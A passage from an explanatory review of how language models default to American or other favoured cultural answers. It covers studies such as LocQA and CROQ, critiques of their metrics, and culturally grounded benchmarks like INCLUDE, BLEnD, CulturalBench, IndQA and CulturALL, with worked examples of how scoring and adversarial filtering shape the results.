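Here P_obs(c) is locale c's share of all matches between the model's responses and the local answers. An answer that is right in several locales counts as a match for each. P_exp(c) is the share c would get from a model that picked locales at random. A value above 1 means the model favours the locale. To get one figure per model, Mor-Lan and colleagues average the distance of these values from 1.

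Suppose a small Spanish test has three locales and two questions. The emergency number is 112 in Spain and 911 in Mexico and the United States, and the currencies are the euro, the peso and the dollar. The American answer is right in two of the three locales on one question and in one of three on the other, so P_exp is 0.50. Four habits of answering would score as follows:

| Habit | B_US | B_R, Spain | B_R, Mexico | B_R, US | Average distance from 1 |
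|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers for Spain | −0.50 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Always answers for Mexico | 0 | 0 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Always answers for the US | 0.50 | 0 | 0.89 | 1.78 | 0.63 |
| Lists every valid answer | 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.19 |

In the real test, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses on average, against an expected 26%, which gives a bias of 0.24. Models ranged from about zero (Falcon 3) to 0.42 (Grok 4). The bias was 0.30 on questions about the state and the country but 0.05 on questions about law. Part of this difference arises because legal questions, such as whether jaywalking can bring a fine, have few possible answers. The American answer is already right in 54% of cases, which leaves less room for bias to appear.

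Mor-Lan and colleagues also sorted the American answers by how they came about:

| Type | What the model does | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | gives the local answer and adds the American one | 17.5% |
| Selection | picks the option that the US shares, where the language has several valid ones | 8.7% |
| Erasure | gives the American answer in place of the local one | 6.5% |
| Framing | explains the local answer by contrast with the US | 1.4% |

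The rest, about 16% of responses, were coincidences like the Indonesian drinking age. Erasure does the most obvious harm. For example, one model, asked in French when the constitution was signed, gave the date of the American one. But erasure is much rarer than the headline figure of 50% might suggest. In the most common case, the user gets the right local answer with an American one beside it.

### A list can look like a bias

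In the small Spanish test, a model that lists every valid answer has the same US bias as one that always answers for the United States. This happens because P_obs counts the American answer wherever it appears in a response, while P_exp assumes one answer per question. Listing more answers therefore tends to raise a model's score.

The judge's list of answers adds to the problem, because the judge can count only the answers on it. Mor-Lan and colleagues' example of intrusion is a model's reply to a question in Korean asking for "my" international phone code. The model said that it depends on the location, and gave the codes for Korea, for the United States and Canada, and for Japan. The judge could match the Korean and American codes, but Japan's was not on its list. In Japanese, Italian, Hindi and Hebrew, which have one locale each, the American answer is normally the only extra answer that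 can count.

This affects one of the study's main findings, on post-training. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared base models of 4 to 72 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. They gave every model three neutral examples first, such as "What is 2+2?", so that the base models would answer in the right form. The tuned versions had a higher US bias in every model family and usually a lower regional bias. They also listed more answers, and the increase in listing correlated with the increase in US bias at 0.95.

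Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that tuned models try to be helpful by offering several answers and keep choosing the United States as the extra one. That may well be true, but a model could show the same pattern without favouring the United States. In the Spanish example, US bias would rise from 0 to 0.50 and regional bias would fall from 0.63 to 0.19 if a model simply switched from Mexican answers to full lists. Some of the 0.95 therefore comes from the counting method.

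The paper's appendices don't settle how much long lists affect the result. One appendix leaves out the 18.2% of responses in which the judge found no answer from its list, and the ranking of the models barely changes (rank correlation 0.81). Missing answers therefore don't explain the result, but this check doesn't test the effect of long lists. It would help to score only the responses that give a single answer. Another test could add answers from a few unrelated countries, such as Japan and Brazil, to the judge's list and check whether the American answer turns up more often than theirs. For now, the 6.5% of responses with erasure is the safest evidence of an American default in other languages, because listing several answers cannot produce erasure.

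Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, distinguished responses that covered several countries from those that covered only one. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.4, 60 short topics such as "Legal protections against discrimination" in English and Chinese, and a bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 responses by country. In English, with no further instructions, the models from American developers gave a purely American answer in 29% of responses, compared several countries in 35%, and stayed general in another 35%.

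When Wang and Suresh told the models to give only one answer, 74.5% of the English responses across all seven models were American. The models from Chinese developers chose the United States more often (81%) than those from American developers (70%). So a model that usually hedges can still have a strong default, which appears when it must give a single answer.

The results for Chinese fit less well with a worldwide American default. Under the same instruction, 53.3% of the responses were about China and most of the others were general. None of the responses from American developers' models were about the United States, and under 6% of those from Chinese developers' models were. Chinese is unusual in having a great deal of text and one dominant country, so the result may not apply to Indonesian or Hebrew.

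### Large countries and small ones

LocQA's regional measure shows that models favour some countries over others that share the same language. In Spanish, the models over-represented the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In English, they favoured the United States over Australia, New Zealand and South Africa.

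Mor-Lan and colleagues compared each locale's score with the number of people there who speak the language. The logarithm of that number explained 41% of the variation in scores, while the number itself explained only 14%. A locale with ten times as many speakers scored 0.19 higher on average. If the models had picked countries in proportion to their speakers, scores would have risen in a straight line with the number of speakers. Small countries therefore do better than their size alone would predict.

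More than half of the variation remains unexplained. Congo has far more French speakers than Belgium or Switzerland but is among the less favored countries, which suggests that the amount of text about a country matters too. LocQA can't separate the effect of population from that of text, because populous countries usually produce more text.

### When the user names the country

Naming the country should help a model that knows the local answer but doesn't use it by default. Veselovsky and colleagues measured this effect as the *explicit–implicit localization gap*. They used questions with two answer options, typically one American and one local. They compared accuracy on English questions that followed a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" with accuracy on Turkish questions where only the language indicated the country.

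The gap was more than 10 percentage points for most models and languages. It was smaller in larger models, falling from 35 points in Gemma 2 9B to 22 in Gemma 2 27B, and from 37 in Llama 3.1 8B to 20 in Llama 3.1 70B, all models from 2024. The two conditions also differ in language, so a model that reads Turkish badly will have a wider gap whatever it assumes about the user. But adding a single local word to the start of the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a city, closed most of the gap, which would be unlikely if poor Turkish were the main cause.

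One result doesn't fit the idea of an American default. When asked in English with no country stated, Gemma 2 9B chose the American option only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Adding that the user lived in the United States raised this to about 90%, so the model doesn't seem to have assumed an American user just because the question was in English.

Naming the country also has a drawback. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write short stories from prompts that did or didn't name a country, 30 times per prompt. When the country was named, the stories resembled one another more and contained more stereotypes, according to an AI judge. The increase in similarity was clear for the Gemma and Llama models but within the margin of error for GPT-4o.

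*The Culture Within* (2026) compares documented behaviour in five English-speaking countries with that in 70 others. When three open models were given people's values but not their country, the models' answers fitted the English-speaking countries better by 20 to 22 points. Adding the country cut the gap to between 6 and 7 points, so people outside those five countries have to supply more context to get an equally good answer. Even then, a model may recognise the right behaviour without suggesting it. When the models had picked the documented behaviour from a list of options, their free answers matched it only 65% to 81% of the time.

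A model can also infer where the user lives without using that information in its answer. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) gave models a short conversation with clues such as the name of a French shop, then showed them a picture of an object such as a thermometer. With one clue, the models could name the user's country about 80% of the time when asked. The share of answers in the right unit rose much more slowly as clues were added. Instructing the models to infer the user's background before answering closed most of the gap.

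One version of LocQA names the country, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" More accurate models made fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors contained the American answer. The correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.49 across all models and 0.64 among those with more than 70% accuracy. Mor-Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that American bias persists as models improve.

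The bias toward American answers persists as a share of errors, but the number of American errors can still fall. For example, a hypothetical model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, with 20% of its errors American, makes 8 American errors. Another that gets 90 right, with half of its errors American, makes 5. The second model has a higher American share, but fewer of its users receive an American answer. The judge in this part also counted any mention of the American answer, even in a comparison such as "unlike the US". Still, the correlation suggests that other kinds of error disappear faster than American ones.

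### CROQ and the preference for Japan

LocQA can detect only the answers on its list. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) introduces a test without that limit, CROQ (Culture-Related Open Questions). It has 1,320 questions on 66 subjects, from legends and dances to protests and commodity markets. GPT-5.1 drafted the questions, and the researchers reviewed them and produced versions in 24 languages. A typical prompt is a question about what values shape family life "in region/place", followed by "Be brief. Choose yourself the place."

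Eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, answered every question in every language. A judge model then extracted up to five places from each answer. In a manual check of 264 items in four languages, the judge identified the country correctly 98% of the time.

No answer is wrong in CROQ, so the researchers looked at how the answers were distributed. They counted the distinct places that a model named, and calculated the normalised entropy, which shows how evenly the mentions are spread. It is usually defined as

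E = −(Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln n

where pᵢ is place i's share of the mentions and n is the number of places. If a model names four countries equally often, E is 1. If nearly all its mentions go to one of them, E is close to 0.

Most answers were about a country where the language of the question is official. The share of such answers ranged from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini, and also varied by language. The table gives the number of mentions across all eight models, with 10,560 responses per language.

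| Language | Own-country answers | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the US | Distinct places (average per model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31% | 2,893 | 2,028 (own country) | 157 |
| Chinese | 48% | 2,064 | 1,460 | 142 |
| Spanish | 66% | 843 | 588 | 136 |
| Korean | 59% | 1,064 | 1,308 | 112 |
| Swahili | 78% | 230 | 389 | 89 |
| Amharic | 77% | 43 | 106 | 38 |

In the 22 languages that belong to neither country, Japan had 18% more mentions than the United States, though it was ahead in only 11 of them. Its overall lead comes mainly from languages with a lot of text online, such as Chinese, Russian and Spanish. Over all the languages, with own-country answers left out, Japan's lead is 39% (13,261 mentions to 9,518). That comparison is less fair because English counts as an American language, so it drops every mention of the United States in answers to English questions but keeps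 the 2,893 mentions of Japan.

Even in English, the models named Japan over 40% more often than the United States. Excluding own-country answers, five of the eight models named Japan more often, two named the United States more often, and Gemini named them equally often.

Models also named more places in languages with more web text. The rank correlation between the number of places named and the language's share of Common Crawl was 0.84. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues suggest that more training text gives a model a wider view of the world. Part of the correlation arises because most answers in languages with little text were about the home country or missing (31% were missing in Hausa), which left fewer answers that could name other places.

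### What changes between the base model and the assistant

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of eight open models on the English questions. After tuning, mentions of Japan rose in every model, from an average of 148 to 341. Mentions of the United States rose less, from an average of 299 to 343. They increased in four models, including from 146 to 580 in Mistral 7B, and fell in the other four.

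For the OLMo family, whose developer publishes copies from intermediate stages, the researchers could see when the change happened:

| Model | Stage | Japan | US | Distinct places | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | base | 64 | 97 | 102 | 0.84 |
| | after instruction tuning | 130 | 520 | 151 | 0.63 |
| | final | 163 | 566 | 158 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | base | 61 | 216 | 88 | 0.77 |
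| | after instruction tuning | 361 | 390 | 151 | 0.65 |
| | final | 221 | 368 | 161 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3 7B | base | 35 | 186 | 114 | 0.74 |
| | after instruction tuning | 395 | 212 | 145 | 0.66 |
| | final | 478 | 171 | 124 | 0.64 |

Most of the shift came with instruction tuning. The later stages changed much less, so the sharpening effect of preference training cannot be the main cause. Sharpening also exaggerates an existing favourite, whereas the country OLMo 3 favoured changed from the United States to Japan. The example answers used in instruction tuning are a more likely source, and they may explain why two generations of models from the same developer favoured different countries.

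Base models need a different prompt, so the researchers gave them sample questions with answers that named a country, and excluded those countries from the counts. Many of the base models' answers were still unusable, including 608 of 1,320 for OLMo 3. To check whether the prompt caused the difference, the researchers gave the same prompt to tuned OLMo models, which still favoured mainly the United States and Japan.

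Tuned models often name more countries than base models but give a larger share of their answers to a few. The number of distinct places rose from 116 to 149 on average, although it fell in the two larger Qwen models. Normalised entropy, which measures how evenly answers are spread, fell in every model except Gemma 2 9B, where it rose from 0.70 to 0.71, although the paper describes the fall as universal.

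The usual formula for normalised entropy also makes the fall look more widespread than it is. It divides by ln n, where n is the number of countries a model mentions, so a model that adds many countries and mentions each once or twice can score lower even if its answers are no more concentrated. Multiplying the published scores by ln n removes this effect. The spread then still shrinks in nine of the twelve comparisons with a base model, but it grows in both Gemma 2 models and in OLMo 2 32B.

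In both LocQA and CROQ, post-training added to whatever default a model had from pretraining. Tuned models mentioned more places than base models did, with the largest increases for a few favoured places. LocQA's lists weaken its evidence, but CROQ found much the same with a method that can record any country. Pretraining text therefore can't fully explain cultural defaults. Both studies made this comparison only on open models, and CROQ only in English, so the size of the effect in leading commercial models is unknown.

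### Why the favourites differ

The tests disagree partly because they can record different things. In LocQA, the judge's list includes Japan's answer only when the question is in Japanese. If a model asked in Korean or French gave the Japanese emergency number, the test would not count it as a lean towards Japan.

Someone who asks for "the emergency number" wants the one that works where they are, so the answer shows which country the model treats as the user's. CROQ, by contrast, instructs the model to choose a place, so the question becomes a request for an example. A model may pick Japan because it is a natural example of a country with distinctive legends, food and crafts, without treating the user as Japanese. The results by topic fit this reading, since the United States led on economy and geography, and Japan dropped to third or fourth place on politics and history. CROQ is therefore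 a better guide to which cultures a model picks as examples than to which country it treats as the user's.

Other tests suggest that a model's default may not match any single country. When Miao and colleagues gave no clue to the user's country, the models mostly declined to guess it, and those that guessed usually said the United States. Yet the same models gave prices in dollars but temperatures and distances in metric units, which Americans rarely use. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compares what models write about abstract concepts with and without a named culture. For "time", the text with no named culture was closer to the American version than to the Indian or Brazilian one, but for "success" it was closer to the Japanese version than to the American one.

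When a question names no country, a model's answers can also be closer to those it gives for a particular country than to those people there give. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate how acceptable various kinds of behaviour are in 150 situations. When no society was named, three of the models gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. But when the same ratings were compared with survey responses from people in 90 societies, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest.

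### Is it reasonable to assume the likeliest user?

A developer could reply that some default is unavoidable and that the most common user's country is the sensible choice. If 60% of the people who ask in English when school starts live in the United States, "September" will be right more often than any other single answer. Asking everyone where they live would annoy the majority to help the rest.

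Giving American answers to English questions is defensible if the developer knows that most of the users are American. The same reasoning doesn't justify describing the American constitution in reply to a question in French, because few people who write in French live in the United States. A country's share of the training data is also poor evidence of its share of users. Even when a default is right 60% of the time, the errors fall on the same people every time, so users in Accra or Auckland get a worse product.

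Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, treat the choice between guessing, listing and asking as a trade-off. They score a conversation as

R = accuracy − α × (number of clarifying questions) − β × (number of words in the answer)

A response's score is its accuracy, from 0 to 100, minus a penalty of α for asking the user a question and β for each word. Suppose the most likely country covers 60% of users, a guess takes 5 words, and a list that covers everyone takes 25. Guessing scores 60 − 5β on average, listing scores 100 − 25β, and asking scores 100 − α − 5β. Asking beats guessing if α is less than 40, and listing beats guessing if β is less than 2. If the most likely country covers 95% of users, those limits fall to 5 and 0.25, so guessing is the best choice for a wider range of penalties.

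The best choice therefore depends on the situation. For example, a long list is a nuisance in a spoken answer but easy to skim on a screen. Berant and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 2 9B, to adjust its behaviour to different penalties, which it failed to do from instructions alone. However, their formula treats all mistakes alike. A wrong emergency number can do far more harm than a wrong school date, so a developer would need to penalise some errors much more heavily.

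Models have tended to guess even when they could tell that a question was unclear. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models on 1,000 questions, some of them ambiguous about time, place or meaning. Most of the models recognised well over half of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time when answering. Newer models may be more careful, since those in Wang and Suresh's study often compared countries or kept to general statements.

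Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask for the location when the answer depends on local rules, or else state at the start which country its answer is for. Stating the country takes only a few words. The reply "In most of the United States, in August or early September" serves the American majority and lets a parent in Sydney see that the answer is for somewhere else. LocQA would score this reply the same as an unlabelled "September". A test of defaults should count the two separately, because the unlabelled answer is far more likely to mislead.

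Raters who don't know where the user lives can make the same error as a metric. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators the background missing from vague questions, and this sometimes changed which of two models they rated higher.

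## Tests written by people from the cultures tested

People who live in a place can write questions about it without starting from an American exam, and they will usually notice a wrong answer. Since 2024, several groups have built tests on this local knowledge. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) collects questions that local schools and licensing bodies had already set. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses residents' answers to questions about everyday life. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses questions that people wrote and a chatbot got wrong, and *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains practical problems set in particular places.

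| Test | Typical subject | Size | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCLUDE-2.0 | the speed limit, in a driving exam | over 220,000 questions, 91 languages | 79.7% (Gemini 3.5 Flash, 2026) |
| BLEnD | a common snack for preschool children in a given country | 52,557 questions, 16 countries and regions | 98.5% on multiple choice (competition entry, 2026) |
| CulturalBench | what Singaporeans use to reserve seats (a packet of tissues) | 1,227 questions, 45 countries and regions | 61.5% on the harder format (GPT-4o, 2024) |
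| CulturALL | flowers for a late-August festival in China | 2,610 questions, 51 countries and regions | 44.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search) |

The scores depend at least as much on how the tests' makers chose and marked the questions as on the models' abilities, so they don't show that models know everyday life well and are bad at practical problems.

### Local examinations

The first version of INCLUDE had 197,243 questions from 1,926 exams in 52 countries. These were school and university exams, professional exams in fields such as law and medicine, and tests for driving and marine licences. Native speakers checked that the software had copied the questions correctly. GPT-4o, the best model tested in 2024, got about 77% right.

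Some local exams test subjects that need no regional knowledge, such as mathematics and physics. Romanou and colleagues put 34.4% of the questions in this category. They labelled whole exams, though, so a question about percentages in a law exam would count as regional. For INCLUDE-2.0 they had GPT-5.5 label each question separately. Two people labelled 100 of the questions themselves and agreed with the model about 80% of the time.

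The newer version has four types of question. The table shows Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy on each, in the original language and in English translation.

| Type of question | Example | Original | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere | a law of physics | 81.1% | 75.5% |
| Answer depends on the region | the voting age | 77.7% | 69.7% |
| Widely documented regional fact | a major historical event | 86.4% | 81.7% |
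| Fact found mainly in local sources | a traditional instrument | 75.2% | 63.3% |

After translation, the model scored 11.9 points lower on questions about facts found mainly in local sources and 5.6 points lower on questions with the same answer everywhere, where the language should matter least. GPT-5.5 did the translation, and people did not check all of it, so mistranslation may account for part of both drops.

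Like most cultural benchmarks, INCLUDE-2.0 names the country in its prompts, so it reveals little about which culture a model assumes when none is named. The original study tested prompts with and without the region. Adding the region did not help GPT-4o, whose score went from 77.3% to 76.2%, probably because the language and the options already made the country clear. A Greek examiner writing a question on speed limits has no reason to include the American limit as an option, so the question may never reveal a model's bias towards America.

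### Everyday life

Exams cover what schools and governments consider worth knowing. To test more everyday knowledge, Myung and colleagues asked people in each country or region, including West Java and northern Nigeria, to suggest questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. They removed questions that applied to only one place and turned the rest into 500 templates. Five people from each place then each gave up to three answers to every question.

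Because everyone answered the same questions, BLEnD allows more direct comparisons between places than a set of unrelated exams does. In 2024, the models averaged 79.2% on short-answer questions about the United States in English but 12.2% on those about Ethiopia in Amharic. Poor Amharic could explain much of that gap. It's a less likely explanation for GPT-4's results in Korean, where the model scored 31.6 points higher on South Korea than on North Korea. (Myung and colleagues had trouble finding North Koreans to take part, so that answer key is less certain.)

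The multiple-choice version is in English, and its wrong options are answers from other places. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) describes each option as representing a different country or region. Researchers can therefore see which place's answer a model picks when it is wrong. This design also makes the questions easier, because a model can sometimes match an option to a country without knowing the custom. Chiu and colleagues demonstrated this kind of shortcut on their own multiple-choice questions. Without looking at the question, they always picked the option closest in meaning to the name of the culture and got 40% right, compared with 25% for guessing.

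Scores on BLEnD's multiple-choice questions are now very high. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition based on BLEnD, the best entry averaged 98.5%. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 scored 95.2% for the United States, 79.9% for Azerbaijan and 77.2% for Ethiopia. The organisers did not provide BLEnD as training data, but its questions and answers have been public since 2024, so the underlying models may have been trained on them. The gaps between GPT-4.1's country scores are probably more informative than the winner's average.

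### Questions written to defeat a model

Test makers can delay saturation through *adversarial filtering*, which means keeping only the questions that current models get wrong. For CulturalBench, each contributor described a custom they knew, such as reserving a seat with a packet of tissues. An AI assistant turned the description into a multiple-choice question, and the contributor revised it until a chatbot answered wrongly.

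Five people from the place each question was about then voted on its answer options. Chiu and colleagues kept a question only if at least four of them chose the same option, which left 1,227 of 2,486 questions. The best model scored 88% on the ordinary multiple-choice version. The harder version presents each of the four options separately and asks whether it is true or false. On this version, GPT-4o scored 61.5%, the weakest model scored 21.4%, and people scored 92.6%. A model presumably has to judge all four options correctly to get the mark, because random guessing would otherwise score 50%, well above the weakest model.

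Accuracy was about 20 points lower on questions with several right answers. When asked which utensils Chinese people usually use, a model may accept chopsticks and reject spoons. Ordinary multiple-choice questions would mostly miss this kind of mistake about how varied a culture is.

OpenAI filtered questions in a similar way for IndQA, its test of knowledge about India. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) explains that the best models had similarly high scores on MMMLU, the company's translated exam. IndQA has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The questions cover ten subjects, such as food, law, literature and sport. The 261 Indian experts who wrote and reviewed them include journalists, linguists, a chess grandmaster and a Telugu film actor.

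The answers are free text. For each question, an expert lists what a good answer should include or avoid and gives each item a number of points. A language model checks the answer against this list, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available. Suppose a question about a festival dish gives 5 points for naming it, 3 for explaining its link to the harvest and 2 for not confusing it with a dish from a neighbouring state. An answer that names the right dish and avoids the confusion but doesn't mention the harvest scores 70%. Unlike a multiple-choice test, this method gives partial credit within a question, but it depends on a model to do the marking.

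OpenAI tried each draft question on its strongest models at the time (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept only the questions that most of these models failed to answer acceptably.

### How the filter lowers a score

Suppose there are 1,000 draft questions and four equally knowledgeable models, each of which gets 60% right. Three of the models act as the filter, and a question stays in the test if at least two of them fail. If every question is equally hard and the models' errors are unrelated, the probability that a question stays is

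3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

so the test has 352 questions. A filtering model can be right on one of these only if the other two were wrong, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.096. That gives it 96 correct answers, or 27%. The fourth model was not part of the filter and still scores 60%.

Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so in a more realistic version, each model gets 90% of 500 easy questions right and 30% of 500 hard ones. Every model still averages 60% on the drafts, but the filter now removes almost all the easy questions.

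| Draft questions | Questions kept | Each filtering model | Equally good outside model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 352 | 27% | 60% |
| Half easy, half hard | 406 | 19% | 32% |

Both kinds of model now score lower, and the models used for filtering still do worse. A low score on a filtered test therefore doesn't show that a model knows little about India, or that an OpenAI model knows less than a higher-scoring competitor. OpenAI says that the filter could put its models at a disadvantage.

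OpenAI plans to use IndQA mainly to track progress within a family of models, but the filter can distort that as well. GPT-4o starts from an artificially low score, so a successor that is no better overall but makes different mistakes will seem to have improved, by 33 points in the first example. OpenAI reported at launch that its models had improved significantly over time and still had substantial room for improvement, but some of the reported gain may come from the filter.

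OpenAI also warns against using IndQA to compare languages, because the questions differ between them. If the Tamil experts wrote harder questions than the Marathi experts, a model would score lower in Tamil even if it knew both languages equally well. The same problem affects INCLUDE, since one country's exams may be harder than another's. A statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty can correct for some of this.

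### Practical tasks set in a place

CulturALL comes closer to how most people use chatbots than tests that ask a model to pick a true statement about a country from a list. One of its examples, in Chinese, is about choosing flowers in late August. The model has to work out which festival falls then, recall its customs and what different flowers symbolise, and combine these.

CulturALL's prompts usually don't name the country, unlike those in INCLUDE-2.0, so the model has to infer it from the language, institutions and other details. When Lin and colleagues translated the questions into English, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 44.5% to 36.4%. They suggest that translation loses some of the cultural context. It also removes the original language, one of the main clues to the country, so some of the extra errors may be answers for the wrong place. Sorting the wrong answers by the country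 they fit would show how many of them are.

The low scores result partly from the test's design. Lin and colleagues considered a draft question hard enough if at most one of three models got it right, and asked the writers to make the others harder. One method was to replace something familiar with something obscure, such as Hong Kong with a hiking trail there. Such changes make the test less like the everyday questions it is meant to represent. The team also removed every question that all 15 of the tested set-ups got right, which lowered every score. The 44.5% score, 6.6 points of which came from web search, is not a good guide to what current models can do, because the models tested date from August 2025 or earlier.

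CulturALL also relied less on local people than its aims suggest. Volunteers from China who had studied the relevant language wrote or checked the Japanese, Korean, Spanish and English questions. The annotator for Japanese had lived in Japan for one year. For some questions, the team searched Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, for posts about other countries and had GPT-4o turn them into problems. A question about Spain could therefore come from a Chinese tourist's post and enter the test without anyone from Spain seeing it.

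### Trivia and majority answers

Some researchers object to testing culture with facts at all. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviews the limitations acknowledged in 57 papers on culture and language technology. These included covering only a few cultures (40% of papers), using categories too coarse to show variation within a group (28%), and relying on fixed data even though cultures change (12%).

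Zhou and colleagues attribute these problems to the lack of a theory of culture, and they adopt one from sociolinguistics. Many people in the American Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop", so the word can show where a speaker comes from. Once people notice this, they come to believe that Midwesterners say "pop", and such beliefs can persist after the facts behind them change. For example, Pittsburghers have a reputation for being unpretentious that goes back to the city's industrial working class, although many of them now work in health care or higher education.

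Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model can learn only stereotypes from a dataset of online comments about a group, and that these stereotypes reflect the commenters more than the group. Such a dataset also leaves out anything people do without mentioning it.

This argument is strong against questions drawn from travellers' posts but weak against a driving exam, which tests rules such as speed limits rather than stereotypes. BLEnD falls in between because its annotators describe their own country, but when asked for a "common" snack, they may name the stereotypical one rather than what their own children eat.

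AlKhamissi and colleagues also object to treating the majority's answer as the culture's answer. In a table, they criticise six benchmarks for this, mostly tests of moral judgement. CulturalBench is not among the six, although its four-out-of-five rule removed half of the draft questions. In BLEnD, an average of 3.16 out of five annotators gave the most popular answer to a question, so a typical BLEnD question would have failed that rule. BLEnD's short-answer version keeps the minority answers, but a model gets the same credit for an answer from one annotator as for an answer from all five.

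AlKhamissi and colleagues also criticise most of the benchmarks, including BLEnD and CulturalBench, for using a few annotators to represent a whole group. Five people can't reflect a country's differences in class, age and religion. This matters a lot for questions about wedding customs or how to address an older relative, but hardly at all for the emergency number, which any resident should know.

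The two groups of critics recommend different remedies. AlKhamissi and colleagues want social scientists to help lead the design of tests, and want datasets to record where people disagree. Zhou and colleagues think most developers should pursue a more modest goal they call localization, which means deciding what a product is for and who will use it, then testing whether it works for those people. For a health chatbot, users' medical literacy may matter more than their nationality.

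*Repertoires, Not Scores* raises a related problem, which is that people behave differently in different situations, while most tests treat a changing answer as a fault. It proposes a measure called persistence:

persistence = (shift in preference when the situation changes) / (shift when only incidental details change)

Suppose a model's preference for an indirect request rises by 30 percentage points when the listener is a boss instead of a friend, and by 5 points when the prompt is only reworded. Its persistence is 30 divided by 5, or 6, which suggests the model is responding to the situation. A value near 1 would suggest the changes are mostly noise.

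### Patterns across 170 countries

One way to answer the trivia criticism is to test how a model's facts fit together. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025) argued that a model needs a sense of how cultures vary as well as facts about particular cultures, because some users will come from cultures it has no facts about and because cultures change. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, introduced a test of this that covers 170 countries and nine areas of life, including food, religion, holidays and currency.

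The researchers ask a model the same question about every country and record the probability it gives to each possible answer. They then calculate how similar the answers are for each pair of countries, producing a 170-by-170 matrix. A model may get many individual facts wrong and still get the overall pattern right.

MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026) summarises the matrix with two numbers. Both depend on the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure the strength of its separate patterns. The *effective rank* counts how many distinct patterns the matrix contains. It is usually defined as exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is eigenvalue i's share of the total. The *spectral gap ratio* is higher when countries are more alike. A simple version is (λ₁ − λ₂)/λ₁, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two largest eigenvalues.

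A toy example with four countries shows how to use the two numbers together. A similarity of 1 means two countries have identical answers, and 0 means their answers have nothing in common.

| Pattern | Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Gap ratio | Area of life it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four alike | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | house numbers |
| Two pairs with nothing in common | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | religion |
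| Every two countries half alike | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.8 | food |
| All four different | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 | currency |

Food and currency both have a high effective rank because they vary a lot between countries. Their gap ratios differ because neighbouring cuisines share ingredients and dishes, but most currencies have nothing in common.

As a human standard, the study had 80 people from 16 world regions rank the nine areas by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. All eight models treated food like currency, as if each cuisine were unique to its country. The researchers think models learn national dishes as separate labels and miss the connections between them. The evidence is less clear for national dishes than for food in general, because the people surveyed also placed the national dish near currency. They put convenience foods at the opposite end, next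 to house numbers.

Larger models did not reliably score higher. Llama 8B beat the 70-billion-parameter version, and two sizes of Gemma scored about the same. The researchers also had six models recommend recipes to simulated users in 1,200 conversations. The Llama models, which had done well on the structural test, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes than the Gemma models, which had done well on older factual tests. This does not establish that the structural test predicts usefulness, because the six models came from only a few families, and Llama and Gemma differ in many other ways. The simulated users were based on ten volunteers, seven of whom rated a sample of the conversations and found even the better recipes repetitive.

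The test addresses part of the criticism, because a model can't pass it by memorising a list of national dishes. But it still treats each country as one culture, and its human standard is based on what 80 people expect rather than on records of what people in 170 countries eat. All the models tested were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so it's unknown whether the leading commercial models make the same mistake about food.

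### Averaging a cultural test

Cultural tests include questions about countries that American exams barely cover, so that they can reveal a model's mistakes about those countries. But developers and leaderboards usually report the results as a single average, which can still hide those mistakes.

INCLUDE-2.0 covers 91 languages, not including English, and gives each equal weight. Languages with few questions therefore count as much as the others, but small countries that share a large language can still have little effect on the score. The Spanish part has 14,672 questions, of which 4,327 are from Spain and 20 from Nicaragua. A model that got every Nicaraguan question wrong would lose at most 0.14 points in Spanish and about 0.0015 points overall. The French questions come only from France and Canada, so the overall average contains no information about French speakers in Africa.

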